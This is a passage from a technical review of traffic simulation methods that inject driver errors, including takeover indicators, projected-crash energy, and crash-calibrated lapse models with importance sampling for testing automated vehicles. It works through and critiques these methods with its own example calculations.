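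Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore propose two longer measures. The time to control runs until the driver no longer needs to brake harder than 2 m/s², so it includes the braking itself. The safe time budget runs until the moment of the collision that would follow if nobody acted. It equals the time-to-collision at the warning. The indicator is the difference

$$\Delta T = \text{safe time budget} - \text{time to control}$$

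A negative value counts as a crash and a value below 0.9 s as a critical conflict. The 0.9 s threshold comes from a rule of thumb that drivers need one car length of space for every 16 km/h.

To test the measures, the team reused an older simulation of a four-lane motorway with an on-ramp, in which the automated vehicles kept gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 s and exchanged data by radio to follow closely. Drivers in that simulation took over with no delay, so the team added takeover times of 1.14 to 3.04 s afterwards, based on an experiment with real drivers. It tested five shares of automated vehicles, with five runs each. The table gives averages per run, recalculated from the published counts.

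| Automated share | Vehicles | Takeovers after a collision warning | Takeovers per 100 automated vehicles | Critical conflicts | Crashes | Crashes per 100 takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,588 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 7,991 | 24 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 8,790 | 106 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 10,340 | 336 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 12,662 | 1,139 | 9.0 | 35.6 | 18.2 | 1.6 |

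Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that takeovers make traffic more dangerous as the automated share grows, a risk that earlier simulations ignored. Above a 40 percent share, about one takeover in a hundred ends in a crash, with no steady trend, so the added danger comes from the growing number of takeovers. That number grows partly because the team set traffic at 80 percent of the road's capacity at each share, and close-following vehicles increase that capacity. The fully automated road therefore had 67 percent more vehicles than the road with a 20 percent share. To isolate the effect of automation, a modeller would have to keep the traffic volume fixed.

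The crash counts are far too high. With a fully automated fleet, 18 crashes among 12,662 vehicles on 11 km of road amount to roughly 200 per million miles, about a hundred times the rate on real US roads. The definition of a crash explains part of this. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the safe time budget is 3 s. The driver needs 2.05 s to take over and then brakes at 6 m/s² for 1.67 s until the speeds match. The time to control is 3.72 s, which exceeds the budget, so the indicator records a crash. But the gap closes more slowly as the car brakes. The car closes 20.5 m before braking and 8.3 m during it, 28.8 m in all, and stays clear by a little over a metre. The indicator can also miss crashes when the leader is still slowing down, because the safe time budget is calculated as if the leader kept a constant speed.

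The team also reports that the new indicator found critical cases that the old one missed. In one run at a share of 80 percent, it found three critical conflicts, including a crash, while the old one found none. The comparison was unfair because the old indicator could never have reported a critical case. The team paired each takeover time with a fixed time budget, such as 1.14 s with 3 s, and the smallest difference among the four pairs was 1.86 s, which is above the old indicator's threshold of 1.58 s. The reasoning for including braking time is good, but this comparison does not support it.

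Papadimitriou and colleagues list further limits. They used average takeover times, although slow drivers cause most of the danger. The simulated automation switched back on as soon as the braking eased, which may have hidden some crashes. The results apply to systems that still depend on a person, since no driver would have to take over in a fleet of Level 4 vehicles.

### Many settings and few data

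Models that generate errors from causes need many parameters. The version of the Delft framework in the worked example has about twenty, excluding the car-following formula. These are three headways and their demands, the fractions for automated driving, the points on the awareness curve, the size and length of the takeover task, and the reaction times. Experiments supply ranges for the reaction times, but nobody can measure mental capacity or awareness in the model's units. Calvert and colleagues say they chose the awareness values to produce the behaviour they expected, and they did not calibrate the model to data.

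The framework assumes that the demands of separate tasks add up, which the team admits is incorrect. Looking at a phone and watching the road compete for the driver's eyes, while a conversation may even help a tired driver stay alert.

Different settings can also fit the same data equally well. Van Lint and Calvert simulated rubbernecking, in which drivers slow down to look at something beside the road, and found that several plausible mental mechanisms produced the same congestion. In the worked example, halving the drop in awareness and doubling the largest added delay from 1.4 s to 2.8 s would leave every driver's reaction time unchanged, so a modeller who had only reaction times could not choose between the two settings. But with the second setting, the driver with the phone would perceive the 25 m gap as 22 m instead of 19 m and would brake less hard, so the two settings could give different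 numbers of crashes.

The models also take time to run. In BMW's simulated traffic jam, only 9 of 2,000 drivers crashed, so producing 100 crashes would take about 22,000 runs of that one situation. Siebke estimated the computing time for such studies and proposed minimum standards so that results from different driver models can be compared.

Modellers can start from the code that van Lint and Calvert published for others to use. The best distraction to model first is one that experimenters have measured in more than one way, such as texting. If the same people also judged distances while texting, the two settings above would no longer fit the data equally well. Without such data, a modeller can run both settings and report the crash counts as a range.

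## Projecting a distracted driver over simulated trajectories

Astarita and Giofré use a much cruder model to avoid the many settings and long computing times of the workload models. They think most crashes begin with a driver's momentary failure, so their simulated driver stops reacting for a few seconds and continues at the same speed. They impose this lapse on every vehicle once every second and add up the energy of all the crashes that would result. They call the distracted driver a "zombie" and the vehicle a "bullet".

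### The procedure

The method works on the output of an ordinary simulation in which nobody makes an error:

1. Simulate the road in VISSIM, Aimsun or Tritone (the Calabrian team's own program) and save the position, speed and direction of every vehicle at every second.
2. Pick one moving vehicle at one second. Its driver is now distracted.
3. Move the vehicle on at its current speed for a fixed distraction time Δ*T*, which Astarita and Giofré set between 1 and 7 s. Do this three times, once straight ahead, once at 15 degrees to the left and once at 15 degrees to the right. All other vehicles keep to their saved trajectories.
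4. Check whether the outline of the vehicle crosses the outline of another vehicle or of a roadside object.
5. If it does, stop there and calculate the energy of the crash.
6. Repeat for every moving vehicle and every second, and add up the energies.

If a road has 100 moving vehicles on average, one simulated hour contains 360,000 lapses and more than a million projected paths, so even a short simulation produces many crashes.

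The straight path comes from the Roadside Safety Analysis Program, a US tool that simulates single vehicles leaving the road at random places and estimates the damage. Its developers chose straight paths because they had little data on how drivers steer after leaving the road. Astarita and Giofré project the same kind of path through simulated traffic, so the vehicle can also hit other vehicles.

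Suppose a car follows another at 25 m/s with a gap of 24 m, VISSIM's default at that speed. The leader slows at 2.5 m/s² for 4 s and then continues at 15 m/s. In the saved simulation the follower slows too, but the projection keeps it at 25 m/s. The gap shrinks by 20 m while the leader is slowing and closes 0.4 s later, so the cars collide after 4.4 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s. The projection includes this crash if the distraction lasts 5 s but not if it lasts 3 s.

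If the leader had also kept travelling at 25 m/s, the projected car would never have reached it, however short the gap. Short headways therefore add to the total mainly where traffic slows, such as at queues and junctions. A modeller who wants to study the effects of a leader's emergency stop has to simulate that stop as well.

Anyone rebuilding the method should check for overlaps more than once a second. Astarita and Giofré count 15 positions for a distraction time of 5 s, or one per second on each of the three paths. Two 4.3 m cars meeting head-on at 50 km/h each would overlap for only about 0.3 s, so checking once a second would miss roughly seven in ten such collisions.

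### The energy of a crash

The energy formula assumes that the two vehicles stick together after the impact. Physicists call this a perfectly inelastic collision. Momentum is the same before and after, so the common velocity *V* of the wreck follows from the masses and the velocities before impact:

$$V = \frac{m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

The velocities are vectors, so the formula also covers vehicles that meet at an angle. The energy that goes into deforming the vehicles is the kinetic energy before the crash minus the kinetic energy after it:

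$$\Delta K = \tfrac12 m_1 v_1^2 + \tfrac12 m_2 v_2^2 - \tfrac12 (m_1+m_2)V^2$$

Inserting *V* and putting everything over $m_1+m_2$ cancels most of the terms and leaves

$$\Delta K = \frac12\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,|v_1-v_2|^2$$

The energy depends only on the masses and the difference between the velocities. If the follower in the rear-end case above weighs 1,000 kg and the leader 1,500 kg, the mass term is 1,000 × 1,500 / 2,500 = 600 kg and the energy is ½ × 600 × 10² = 30,000 J, or 30 kJ. The next table compares this crash with a head-on collision between the same cars at the same speeds.

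| | Rear-end | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 1,000 kg car | 25 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the 1,500 kg car | 15 m/s, same direction | 15 m/s, opposite direction |
| Speed of the wreck | 19 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Crash energy | 30 kJ | 480 kJ |
| Speed change of the 1,000 kg car | 6 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Speed change of the 1,500 kg car | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |

The lighter car always undergoes the larger speed change, so its occupants face the greater risk. Astarita and Giofré suggest using this change, called Delta-V, to estimate the probability of death or injury as (Δ*V*/*α*)^*k*, with constants *α* and *k* fitted to crash records. In total energy, 16 of these rear-end crashes count as much as one head-on crash. But with *k* = 4, roughly the value that Hans Joksch proposed in 1993 for drivers' deaths, the head-on crash is 256 times as likely as one rear-end crash to kill the driver of the lighter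 car. A planner who cares mostly about deaths should therefore add up the death probabilities rather than the energies.

Real cars rebound slightly, separating at about 0.4 times their closing speed in low-speed bumper impacts and 0.1 times in faster ones, so they absorb 84 and 99 percent, respectively, of the energy the formula gives. This error is small, but ignoring where the vehicles touch causes a larger one, because the formula treats two cars that clip each other's corners in opposite lanes as a full frontal collision.

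### Barriers, trees and the Z notation

Astarita and Giofré label each version of their indicator with its settings. In $Z_{3-15-0.80}$, the distraction lasts 3 s, the sideways paths deviate by 15 degrees, and the straight paths get 80 percent of the weight. The left and right paths split the remaining 20 percent equally. When the last setting is 1/3, all three directions get equal weight.

The two introductory examples follow a 1,000 kg car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) along 1 km of road. The trip takes 40 s, so at one lapse per second the car has 40 lapses. In each lapse, the straight path hits nothing and the two sideways paths end in crashes, for a total of 80 crashes. If a concrete wall lines both sides of the road, only the part of the speed directed at the wall counts, which is 25 × sin 15° = 6.47 m/s. If trees stand 5 m apart instead, the car comes to a complete stop and all of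 its kinetic energy counts.

| | Concrete wall | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed that counts | 6.47 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Energy per crash | 20.9 kJ | 312.5 kJ |
| 80 crashes | 1.67 MJ | 25 MJ |
| $Z_{5-15-1/3}$ | 0.56 MJ | 8.3 MJ |

By this measure, the trees are about 15 times as dangerous as the wall. Counting conflicts could not rank the two roads, because a car alone on a road has no conflicts. The angle matters much more for the wall than for the trees, where it has hardly any effect. At 15 degrees, the opening between two trees is only 5 × sin 15° = 1.3 m wide, and a car 1.8 m wide could fit through only at angles above about 21 degrees.

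For the wall, the general formula is

$$Z = \frac{L}{v\,\delta t}\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac12 m\,(v\sin\theta)^2\cdot\tfrac13$$

where *L* is the length of the road, *δt* the time between lapses and *θ* the angle. Halving the time between lapses doubles the total, although the road is exactly as dangerous as before. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy of each crash but halves the number of lapses per kilometre, so the total only doubles.

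The case studies in the same work omit roadside objects. Astarita and Festa (2020) later added them to the software in *Microsimulation and the evaluation of safety levels*, noting that collisions with fixed objects account for more than 40 percent of fatal crashes.

### An undivided road with no conflicts

Astarita and Giofré tested the method on a seafront road in Paola, in southern Italy, where nothing separates the two directions of traffic. They simulated 200 m of it in VISSIM, with 500 vehicles an hour each way, and repeated the simulation 20 times. One version of the road was straight and the other contained a deviation, where the lanes bend out of line. With its default threshold, SSAM found no conflicts on either road, because the paths of oncoming vehicles never cross. The projected drivers did crash:

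| Direction of the projected path | Straight road | Road with deviation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 16 kJ | 378 kJ | 23 times as much |
| 15° left | 1,770 kJ | 1,948 kJ | +10% |
| 15° right | 0.05 kJ | 0.7 kJ | 15 times as much |
| Total | 1,787 kJ | 2,327 kJ | +30% |

Italians drive on the right, so a driver who veers left enters the oncoming lane. These leftward paths account for 99 percent of the energy on the straight road. Where the lanes bend, a driver who fails to steer can also end up in front of oncoming traffic, and the straight-ahead paths account for two thirds of the increase.

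The 30 percent increase assumes that the three directions have equal weight. If the straight paths got 80 percent, as in $Z_{3-15-0.80}$, the same figures would give an increase of 162 percent. The figures rise in all three rows, so the road with the deviation is worse under any weights, but we can't tell how much worse without knowing how often distracted drivers veer rather than go straight. The study does show that conflict counts can entirely miss a real difference between two roads.

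### Two toll plazas and a muddle over labels

Some toll plazas combine express lanes, where drivers pay electronically without stopping, with booths for everyone else. Abuzwidah and Abdel-Aty (2018), in *Crash Risk Analysis Of Different Designs Of Toll Plazas*, compared two layouts of these plazas on Florida expressways. Plazas with the express lanes on the main line and the booths to the side were safer than those with the reverse layout. Crash risk was about 23 percent higher where traffic diverges before the plaza than where it merges afterwards.

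Astarita and Giofré simulated similar layouts in Tritone, sent 19 percent of the traffic to the booths, and calculated $Z_{3-15-1/3}$. The labels in the table are those printed in the preprint.

| Vehicles per hour | D1, "manual collection on the mainline" | D2, "automatic collection on the mainline" | D1 lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 61 MJ | 68 MJ | 10% |
| 1,200 | 219 MJ | 258 MJ | 15% |
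| 1,800 | 1,022 MJ | 1,160 MJ | 12% |
| 2,200 | 1,163 MJ | 1,333 MJ | 13% |
| 2,400 | 1,942 MJ | 2,413 MJ | 20% |

With these labels, putting the booths on the main line is safer, which contradicts the crash records. But according to the accompanying text, the simulation agrees with the records and shows a higher risk with the booths on the main line. The labels are more likely to be wrong than the text, because the text uses "first design" for express lanes on the main line, while the drawing's caption uses it for the booths. However, the captions and the table agree with each other, so the preprint alone is not enough to determine which is wrong.

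The difference matters because other evidence also favours express lanes on the main line. The CMF Clearinghouse, a US database of how changes to roads affect crashes, lists a study of 98 Florida plazas in which converting traditional plazas to that layout cut crashes by 47 percent. If the printed labels are right, the method ranked the two layouts in the wrong order. Anyone citing the toll-plaza study as support for the method should first check the labels in the 2019 journal version. In that version's abstract, Astarita and Giofré present the case studies only as feasibility tests on simple networks, a more modest description than the preprint's.

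The labels don't affect the maps of collision points. The maps show more danger where traffic diverges than where it merges, and so do the crash records, although Astarita and Giofré compared the two only by eye. The table also shows that the total depends strongly on traffic, with four times as many vehicles producing about 32 times as much crash energy in D1.

### Three intersection layouts in two simulators

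For the third case study, Astarita and Giofré counted about 2,900 vehicles in one morning hour at an urban intersection without signals. They simulated this traffic in both VISSIM and Tritone with the existing layout, with traffic lights and with a roundabout. They expected the existing layout to be the least safe and the roundabout the safest.

The traffic lights were safest, followed by the roundabout and then the existing layout. This order was the same in both programs and with distraction times of 3, 5 and 7 s, and it did not change when the team ignored crashes below various energy thresholds. Total energy and average energy per crash differed between the programs. The older method, counting conflicts with SSAM, gave the same ranking, so the projected drivers added no new information at this junction.

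Astarita and Giofré attribute the good result for traffic lights to congestion. Queueing vehicles moved very slowly, so their collisions had little energy. A planner should therefore look at delays as well as crash energy, since a badly timed signal can look safe just because traffic is barely moving.

*The simulation of potential crashes as a new safety performance conflict-based indicator* (Astarita, Guido and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the choice of car-following model changes the result. The study simulated 40 km of an Italian state road in its 2010 and 2019 layouts with four models, including the Intelligent Driver Model and those of Gipps and Wiedemann. Crash energy was higher for the 2019 layout with all four, while SSAM's time-to-collision did not consistently identify the more dangerous layout. The agreement on crash energy is useful because calibration seldom shows which car-following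 model is best. It is partly a result of the method, though, because a projected driver stops obeying the car-following model.

### Nobody evades and every second counts the same

The projection assumes that the distracted driver never looks up in time and that nobody else brakes or swerves. This overstates the number of crashes, more for some types than others. In the rear-end example, the distracted driver has 4.4 s to notice the danger, and many real drivers would. A car that veers left at 25 m/s reaches the path of an oncoming car in about 0.3 s, too quickly for almost anyone to respond. The method therefore probably exaggerates the danger of queues and junctions compared with undivided roads.

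The method also assumes that drivers are equally likely to fail at every moment. Astarita and Giofré acknowledge that real crashes cluster at certain places and in certain traffic conditions. Their method reproduces some of this clustering, because a lapse near a busy junction has more vehicles to hit. It doesn't account for the possibility that drivers may make more errors there, or may put the phone away before they arrive. A modeller could use the workload models from the previous section to estimate the chance of a lapse at each second, then multiply each crash energy by that chance.

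The simulated totals count potential collisions, and converting them into expected crashes requires the real rate of lapses. *Validation of Simulated Safety Indicators with Traffic Crash Data* (Alonso, Astarita and colleagues, 2020) later compared the method with police records in Santander, Spain. Simulating one morning hour at a roundabout produced 21,054 potential collisions, while the police had recorded 25 accidents there in three years. If, for illustration, a driver had a complete lapse once in 1,000 hours of driving, each simulated lapse would have a one in 3.6 million chance of happening. With the three directions weighted equally, the roundabout would then have about 0.002 crashes an hour, or one in every 500 such hours.

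A fixed distraction time can miss crashes that varying times would produce. Astarita and colleagues propose drawing the durations and angles at random, and they expect the same results as long as the averages stay the same. That should hold for drawing the vehicles and moments at random, but not for the duration. The rear-end crash above needs a lapse of at least 4.4 s, so a fixed distraction of 3 s never produces it, but random durations averaging 3 s would sometimes last long enough. Choosing a distribution is also difficult because there is no established one for drivers' mistakes, according to *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation*, a 2020 account of the software.

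Long sideways paths create false crashes. After 7 s at 25 m/s, a car on the 15-degree path is 45 m to the side of its lane. Unless the modeller adds the barriers and buildings in between, the simulated car can hit a vehicle on a different road.

### Adapting the method to mixed traffic

Astarita and Giofré propose using their method to assess mixed traffic, but they did not simulate it, and no published study appears to have done so since. The adaptation needs few changes:

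1. Simulate the fleet at each automated share, with separate driving settings for human drivers and automated vehicles, and keep the traffic volume the same.
2. Project lapses only for vehicles with human drivers. To allow for failures of the automation, project the automated vehicles too, but multiply their crash energies by their failure rate relative to human drivers.
3. Whenever a projected path threatens an automated vehicle, let that vehicle brake after a short delay.
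4. Recalculate the crash, if it still happens, and add up the energies.

Step 3 takes the most work. The original method never changes the saved trajectories, but an automated vehicle that brakes can cause a collision with the car behind it. The program therefore has to simulate the neighbouring vehicles again for a few seconds. Astarita and Giofré describe an earlier study by Wang, Kong and colleagues that did this around vehicles driving much too fast or too slowly, or stopping abruptly.

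Without step 3, the result is known almost in advance. Each lapse adds one contribution to the total, and what the distracted driver hits does not affect whether the crash occurs, because nobody evades. If automated vehicles that never have lapses replace half the human drivers, chosen at random, about half of the contributions disappear and the total falls by about 50 percent. At an automated share of 75 percent, it falls by about 75 percent. This is the formula from the earlier sum with *r* and *e* both set to zero, so the fall comes from the assumption that automated vehicles never fail.

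The fall would not be exactly proportional, because the automated vehicles' driving style also changes how often a distracted driver encounters a slowdown and how much room the driver has left. If automation attracts more traffic, the total can rise steeply, as it did at the toll plaza.

Braking would help much more in some crashes than in others. Suppose a distracted driver runs a red light while an automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is 2 s away from the point where their paths cross. If the automated vehicle detects the danger at once, starts to brake after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 19 m, about 9 m short of that point. Braking helps much less on an undivided road. A car 1.8 m wide that veers left at 90 km/h takes only about 0.3 to 0.8 s after leaving its lane to block the path of a car in the next one. With the same reaction time, an oncoming automated vehicle also travelling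 at 90 km/h could brake for at most 0.3 s, which would remove about a tenth of the crash energy. If a distracted driver is about to hit the automated vehicle from behind, braking would make the crash worse, so the automated vehicle would have to speed up or change lanes.

Dividing the total energy by the number of human lapses simulated can separate the effect of having fewer lapses from changes in how harmful each one is. Energy per lapse stays constant as the automated share grows if automation only removes lapses, and falls if automated vehicles also make the remaining human errors less harmful. *Simulation of Urban Crash Occurrence Based on Real-World Crash Data* (Langer, Kates and Bogenberger, 2023) gives reasons to expect a change. Many failures, such as running a red light, end without a crash because of the road layout, the traffic signals and the reactions of others. Automated vehicles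 may change how many failures end this way by affecting traffic flow, speeds and reaction times.

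## Letting drivers overlook other road users at rates fitted to crash records

In Astarita and Giofré's method, nobody reacts to the distracted driver, and the totals become crash rates only if the modeller knows how often drivers have lapses. Researchers at the University of Michigan instead put the lapses into the running simulation, where other drivers can still brake, and infer their frequency from crash records. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the software, a free simulator designed for testing automated vehicles that runs on top of SUMO. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas.

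### A driver who misses one car

TeraSim's drivers normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters fitted to recorded US driving, and SUMO's default lane-changing rules. These drivers don't crash, so Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) add one kind of error in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier preprint of the same work. At every time step, each driver has a small probability *p* of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a set time *t*. In the preprint, drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs.

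During that time the driver behaves as if the overlooked vehicle did not exist, but still follows, yields to and brakes for everyone else. The outcome depends on the traffic.

| What the driver overlooks | What can follow |
|---|---|
| The car ahead | Rear-end crash |
| A car in the next lane | Dangerous cut-in |
| An oncoming car during a left turn | Crash in the middle of the intersection |
| A car already in the roundabout | Failure to give way |
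| A red light | Collision with crossing traffic |

A lapse's duration matters as much as its frequency. Suppose two cars travel 15 m apart at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and the leader brakes at 4 m/s² for a red light just as the follower's lapse begins.

| Length of lapse | Gap when the driver notices | Braking needed from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 7 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 3 s | none, the cars collide after 2.7 s | – |

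A driver must brake firmly but not unusually hard after a 1 s lapse, and needs an emergency stop close to the limit of the tyres' grip after a 2 s lapse.

The probability applies to each time step, so the right value depends on the step length. With steps of 0.1 s, a probability of 1 in 100,000 gives an average of one lapse in about 2.8 hours of driving. A user who halves the step without halving *p* doubles the number of lapses.

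Sun and colleagues describe a variant in which errors can begin only in risky situations. The modeller defines a trigger, the behaviour that follows and a probability. In their example, a rear-end error becomes possible when a driver is less than 20 m behind a vehicle that is at least 5 m/s slower. The program doesn't have to simulate lapses on empty roads, but the probability now applies to each risky moment instead of each moment of driving, so a modeller can't use the same value in both variants.

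### Working backwards from crash types

The team starts with guessed probabilities and corrects them until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones. Let $p_i$ be the starting probability of error *i*, and let $R_k$ be the recorded rate of crash type *k*, such as rear-end crashes per million miles. A matrix *A* links the two. Its entry $A_{k,i}$ is the rate of type *k* crashes that error *i* contributes. The calibration looks for a factor $I_i$ by which to multiply each probability:

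$$p_i' = I_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad \hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the crash rate that the simulation should produce with the new probabilities. The formula assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes.

The best factors make the total miss, $\sum_k |\hat R_k - R_k|$, as small as possible. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, cannot contain absolute values. The team therefore introduces a slack variable $t_k$ for each crash type, which stands for the size of the miss:

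$$\min_{I,\,t}\ \sum_k t_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad -t_k \le \sum_i A_{k,i}I_i - R_k \le t_k,\qquad 0.5 < I_i < 2$$

The two inequalities keep $t_k$ at least as large as the miss in either direction, and minimising the sum lowers $t_k$ until it equals the miss.

The limits of 0.5 and 2 let each probability at most halve or double in one round, because the proportionality holds only for small changes. If lapses become much more frequent, they start to overlap, or cautious braking by other drivers changes the traffic. After each round, the team reruns the simulation and solves the problem again, until the crash rates settle.

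Liu and colleagues say they define the matrix from studies of crash causes. Such studies can suggest which errors lead to which crashes, but the formula predicts simulated rates only if the matrix's entries also come from the simulation. Anyone rebuilding the method should log the lapse that preceded each simulated crash and recalculate the matrix after every run.

### Two errors and two crash types

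The following numbers are invented, except that the two targets add up to Michigan's recorded 3.0 crashes per million miles. Drivers can overlook the car ahead (error 1) or a car on a crossing path (error 2), and crashes are either rear-end or angle crashes. A first run gives these rates per million miles:

| Crash type | From error 1 | From error 2 | Simulated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
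| Angle | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Error 2 causes some rear-end crashes because a driver who notices the crossing car late brakes hard and the car behind hits theirs. Error 1 causes some angle crashes because the car ahead may be turning.

Without limits, the equations 0.6*I*₁ + 0.2*I*₂ = 1.8 and 0.1*I*₁ + 1.2*I*₂ = 1.2 give *I*₁ = 2.74 and *I*₂ = 0.77. With *I*₁ limited to 2, the linear program sets *I*₂ to 0.83, which matches the angle crashes exactly but predicts 1.37 rear-end crashes instead of 1.8. Raising *I*₂ further would reduce the rear-end shortfall by 0.2 for every 1.2 excess angle crashes it added, so the program keeps *I*₂ at 0.83.

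The team would rerun the simulation with the new probabilities. Suppose error 1, now twice as frequent, causes 1.1 rear-end crashes instead of the predicted 1.2 because some lapses overlap.

| Crash type | From error 1 | From error 2 | Simulated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.10 | 0.17 | 1.27 | 1.8 |
| Angle | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.2 |

The new solution is *I*₁ = 1.50 and *I*₂ = 0.90, both within the limits. Over the two rounds, the probability of error 1 has tripled (2 × 1.50) and that of error 2 has fallen by a quarter (0.83 × 0.90 = 0.75). A single jump to 2.74 would have produced too few rear-end crashes. A third run would show whether the rates need another small correction.

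The calibration adds up the errors in simulated crashes per mile, so rare crash types have little effect on the fit, even though some, such as head-on crashes, are among the deadliest. If the recorded rate of head-on crashes were 0.05 per million miles and the simulation produced none, the penalty would be 0.05, the same as for getting the rate of rear-end crashes wrong by 3 percent. Dividing each error by the recorded rate for that crash type would fix this, and the calibration problem would remain linear.

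As with the workload models, different settings can fit the crash records equally well. If two errors lead to the same mix of crash types, the records can't show which error is more common. This matters if automated vehicles handle one error better than the other.

### Lapses that stand in for every other mistake

Liu and colleagues cite the US survey of crash reasons but simulate only one of its types of error, failures of recognition, which account for about two fifths of crashes. Because they calibrate to the full crash rate, the simulated lapses must be frequent enough to make up for the crashes that the omitted errors would have caused.

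Some of the missing crashes involve no other vehicle. In Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, crashes between vehicles and crashes with pedestrians made up 63.3 percent of those reported in 2021, by the team's count. Overlooking a neighbour can't make a simulated driver run off an empty road, so fitting the simulation to the rate for all crashes produces too many collisions between vehicles.

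This substitution is hard to notice in an all-human simulation because the crash total is still correct. It affects the results once automated vehicles are added, because they can often avoid a collision with another vehicle but cannot prevent a human driver's single-vehicle crash. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many human errors automated vehicles can make harmless.

### Why a test vehicle can't simply drive until it crashes

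At 3 crashes per million miles, a vehicle has to cover about 33 million miles to have 100 crashes, which would take 127 years of nonstop driving at 30 mph. In an all-human simulation, every vehicle adds to the mileage, but a test of one automated vehicle counts only that vehicle's miles.

Importance sampling shortens the test. The program makes dangerous errors far more frequent than they should be and then counts each resulting crash as a fraction of a crash. Let *x* be one test lap, *P*(*x*) its probability in realistic traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. The crash probability per lap is then approximately

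$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in lap } i], \qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the lap ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $s_k$ is the traffic situation at time step *k*, and $u_k$ is what the other drivers do in it. At steps where the program does not alter the other drivers' behavior, the two probabilities are equal, so the step contributes a factor of 1 and leaves the weight unchanged.

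Suppose another driver could overlook the test car at one moment in every lap. The driver does so once in 100,000 laps, and half of these lapses end in a crash, so the true rate is one crash in 200,000 laps. In 10,000 ordinary laps, a tester would expect 0.05 crashes and would almost certainly see none.

Now the program makes the lapse 1,000 times as likely, once in 100 laps. The same 10,000 laps contain about 100 lapses and 50 crashes. Each crash gets the weight 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001, so the 50 crashes count as 0.05. Dividing by 10,000 laps again gives one crash in 200,000, with a standard error of about 14 percent.

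If a simulation samples each of two errors 1,000 times too often, a crash that needs both is weighted as one millionth of a crash. This weight is correct because the two errors would rarely coincide on a real road, but crashes with such small weights add almost nothing to the estimate. Yan (2023) found in *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Michigan dissertation, that changing the traffic only sparsely keeps the estimate unbiased and cuts the required miles by several orders of magnitude. Sun and colleagues put the gain at between 1,000 and 100,000 times.

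An unbiased estimate approaches the rate that the same simulation would give if run unaltered. If the simulated drivers don't lapse the way real drivers do, that rate is wrong, and importance sampling only estimates it faster.

### Choosing which driver errs

At each step the program looks for the driver who poses the greatest danger to the test car. For each action a nearby driver could take, it multiplies the probability of the action by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the test car, then adds up the results to get that driver's criticality. If one driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of overlooking the test car and this would cause a crash 60 percent of the time, the criticality is 0.000006. A second driver who is equally likely to overlook the test car, but would then crash only 10 percent of the time, has a criticality of 0.000001. The program changes only the first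 driver's behaviour.

The test car's response isn't known in advance, so the program estimates the chance of a crash with a model of a human driver in its place. This is a reasonable substitute unless the test car does something no human would do. If the program then estimates that there is no danger, it samples the situation at its natural frequency, and a crash there has a weight of about 1. In the example above, one such crash would raise the total from 0.05 to 1.05 and multiply the estimated rate by 21. The estimate would settle over a long test, but a short test could be far off. Testers should therefore publish the distribution of weights along with the crash rate.

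Part I's formula for the altered probabilities cannot be right, because it multiplies shares that already add up to 1 by 3,000, which gives probabilities far above 1. According to the 2025 preprint, the simulation program multiplies the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000 but caps the result at 0.1 at intersections and 0.01 elsewhere. Without the separate caps, the sample of crashes from different places would be unbalanced and the overall rate would take longer to settle. The table shows the resulting weights.

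| Natural probability | Place | × 3,000 | After the cap | Weight of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | anywhere | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1/3,000 |
| 0.0001 | intersection | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/1,000 |
| 0.0001 | roundabout or main road | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1/100 |

### 2.93 against 3.00

The simulated roads are a copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. It has a main road about 300 m long, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled that in Ann Arbor's records. The team concludes that this confirms the simulation is realistic.

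The match confirms that the calibration worked. According to the 2025 preprint, the team fitted the error probabilities to the same Michigan data to match the crash rate, crash types and locations. The match is therefore not an independent test of whether the drivers err realistically, and neither is the mix of crash types.

An independent test needs quantities that were not used in the calibration. Near-miss distances and post-encroachment times would qualify, and Yan compared both with recorded traffic for a different model, a neural network trained on trajectories. Crash severity could also serve. Part II shows that traffic density, speeds and waiting times at signals vary widely in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare them with.

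The target rate of 3.00 is an average for all of Michigan, including its freeways, while Mcity consists mostly of junctions on city streets. A rate for urban streets would be a better target and would probably be higher.

### What happened to Autoware

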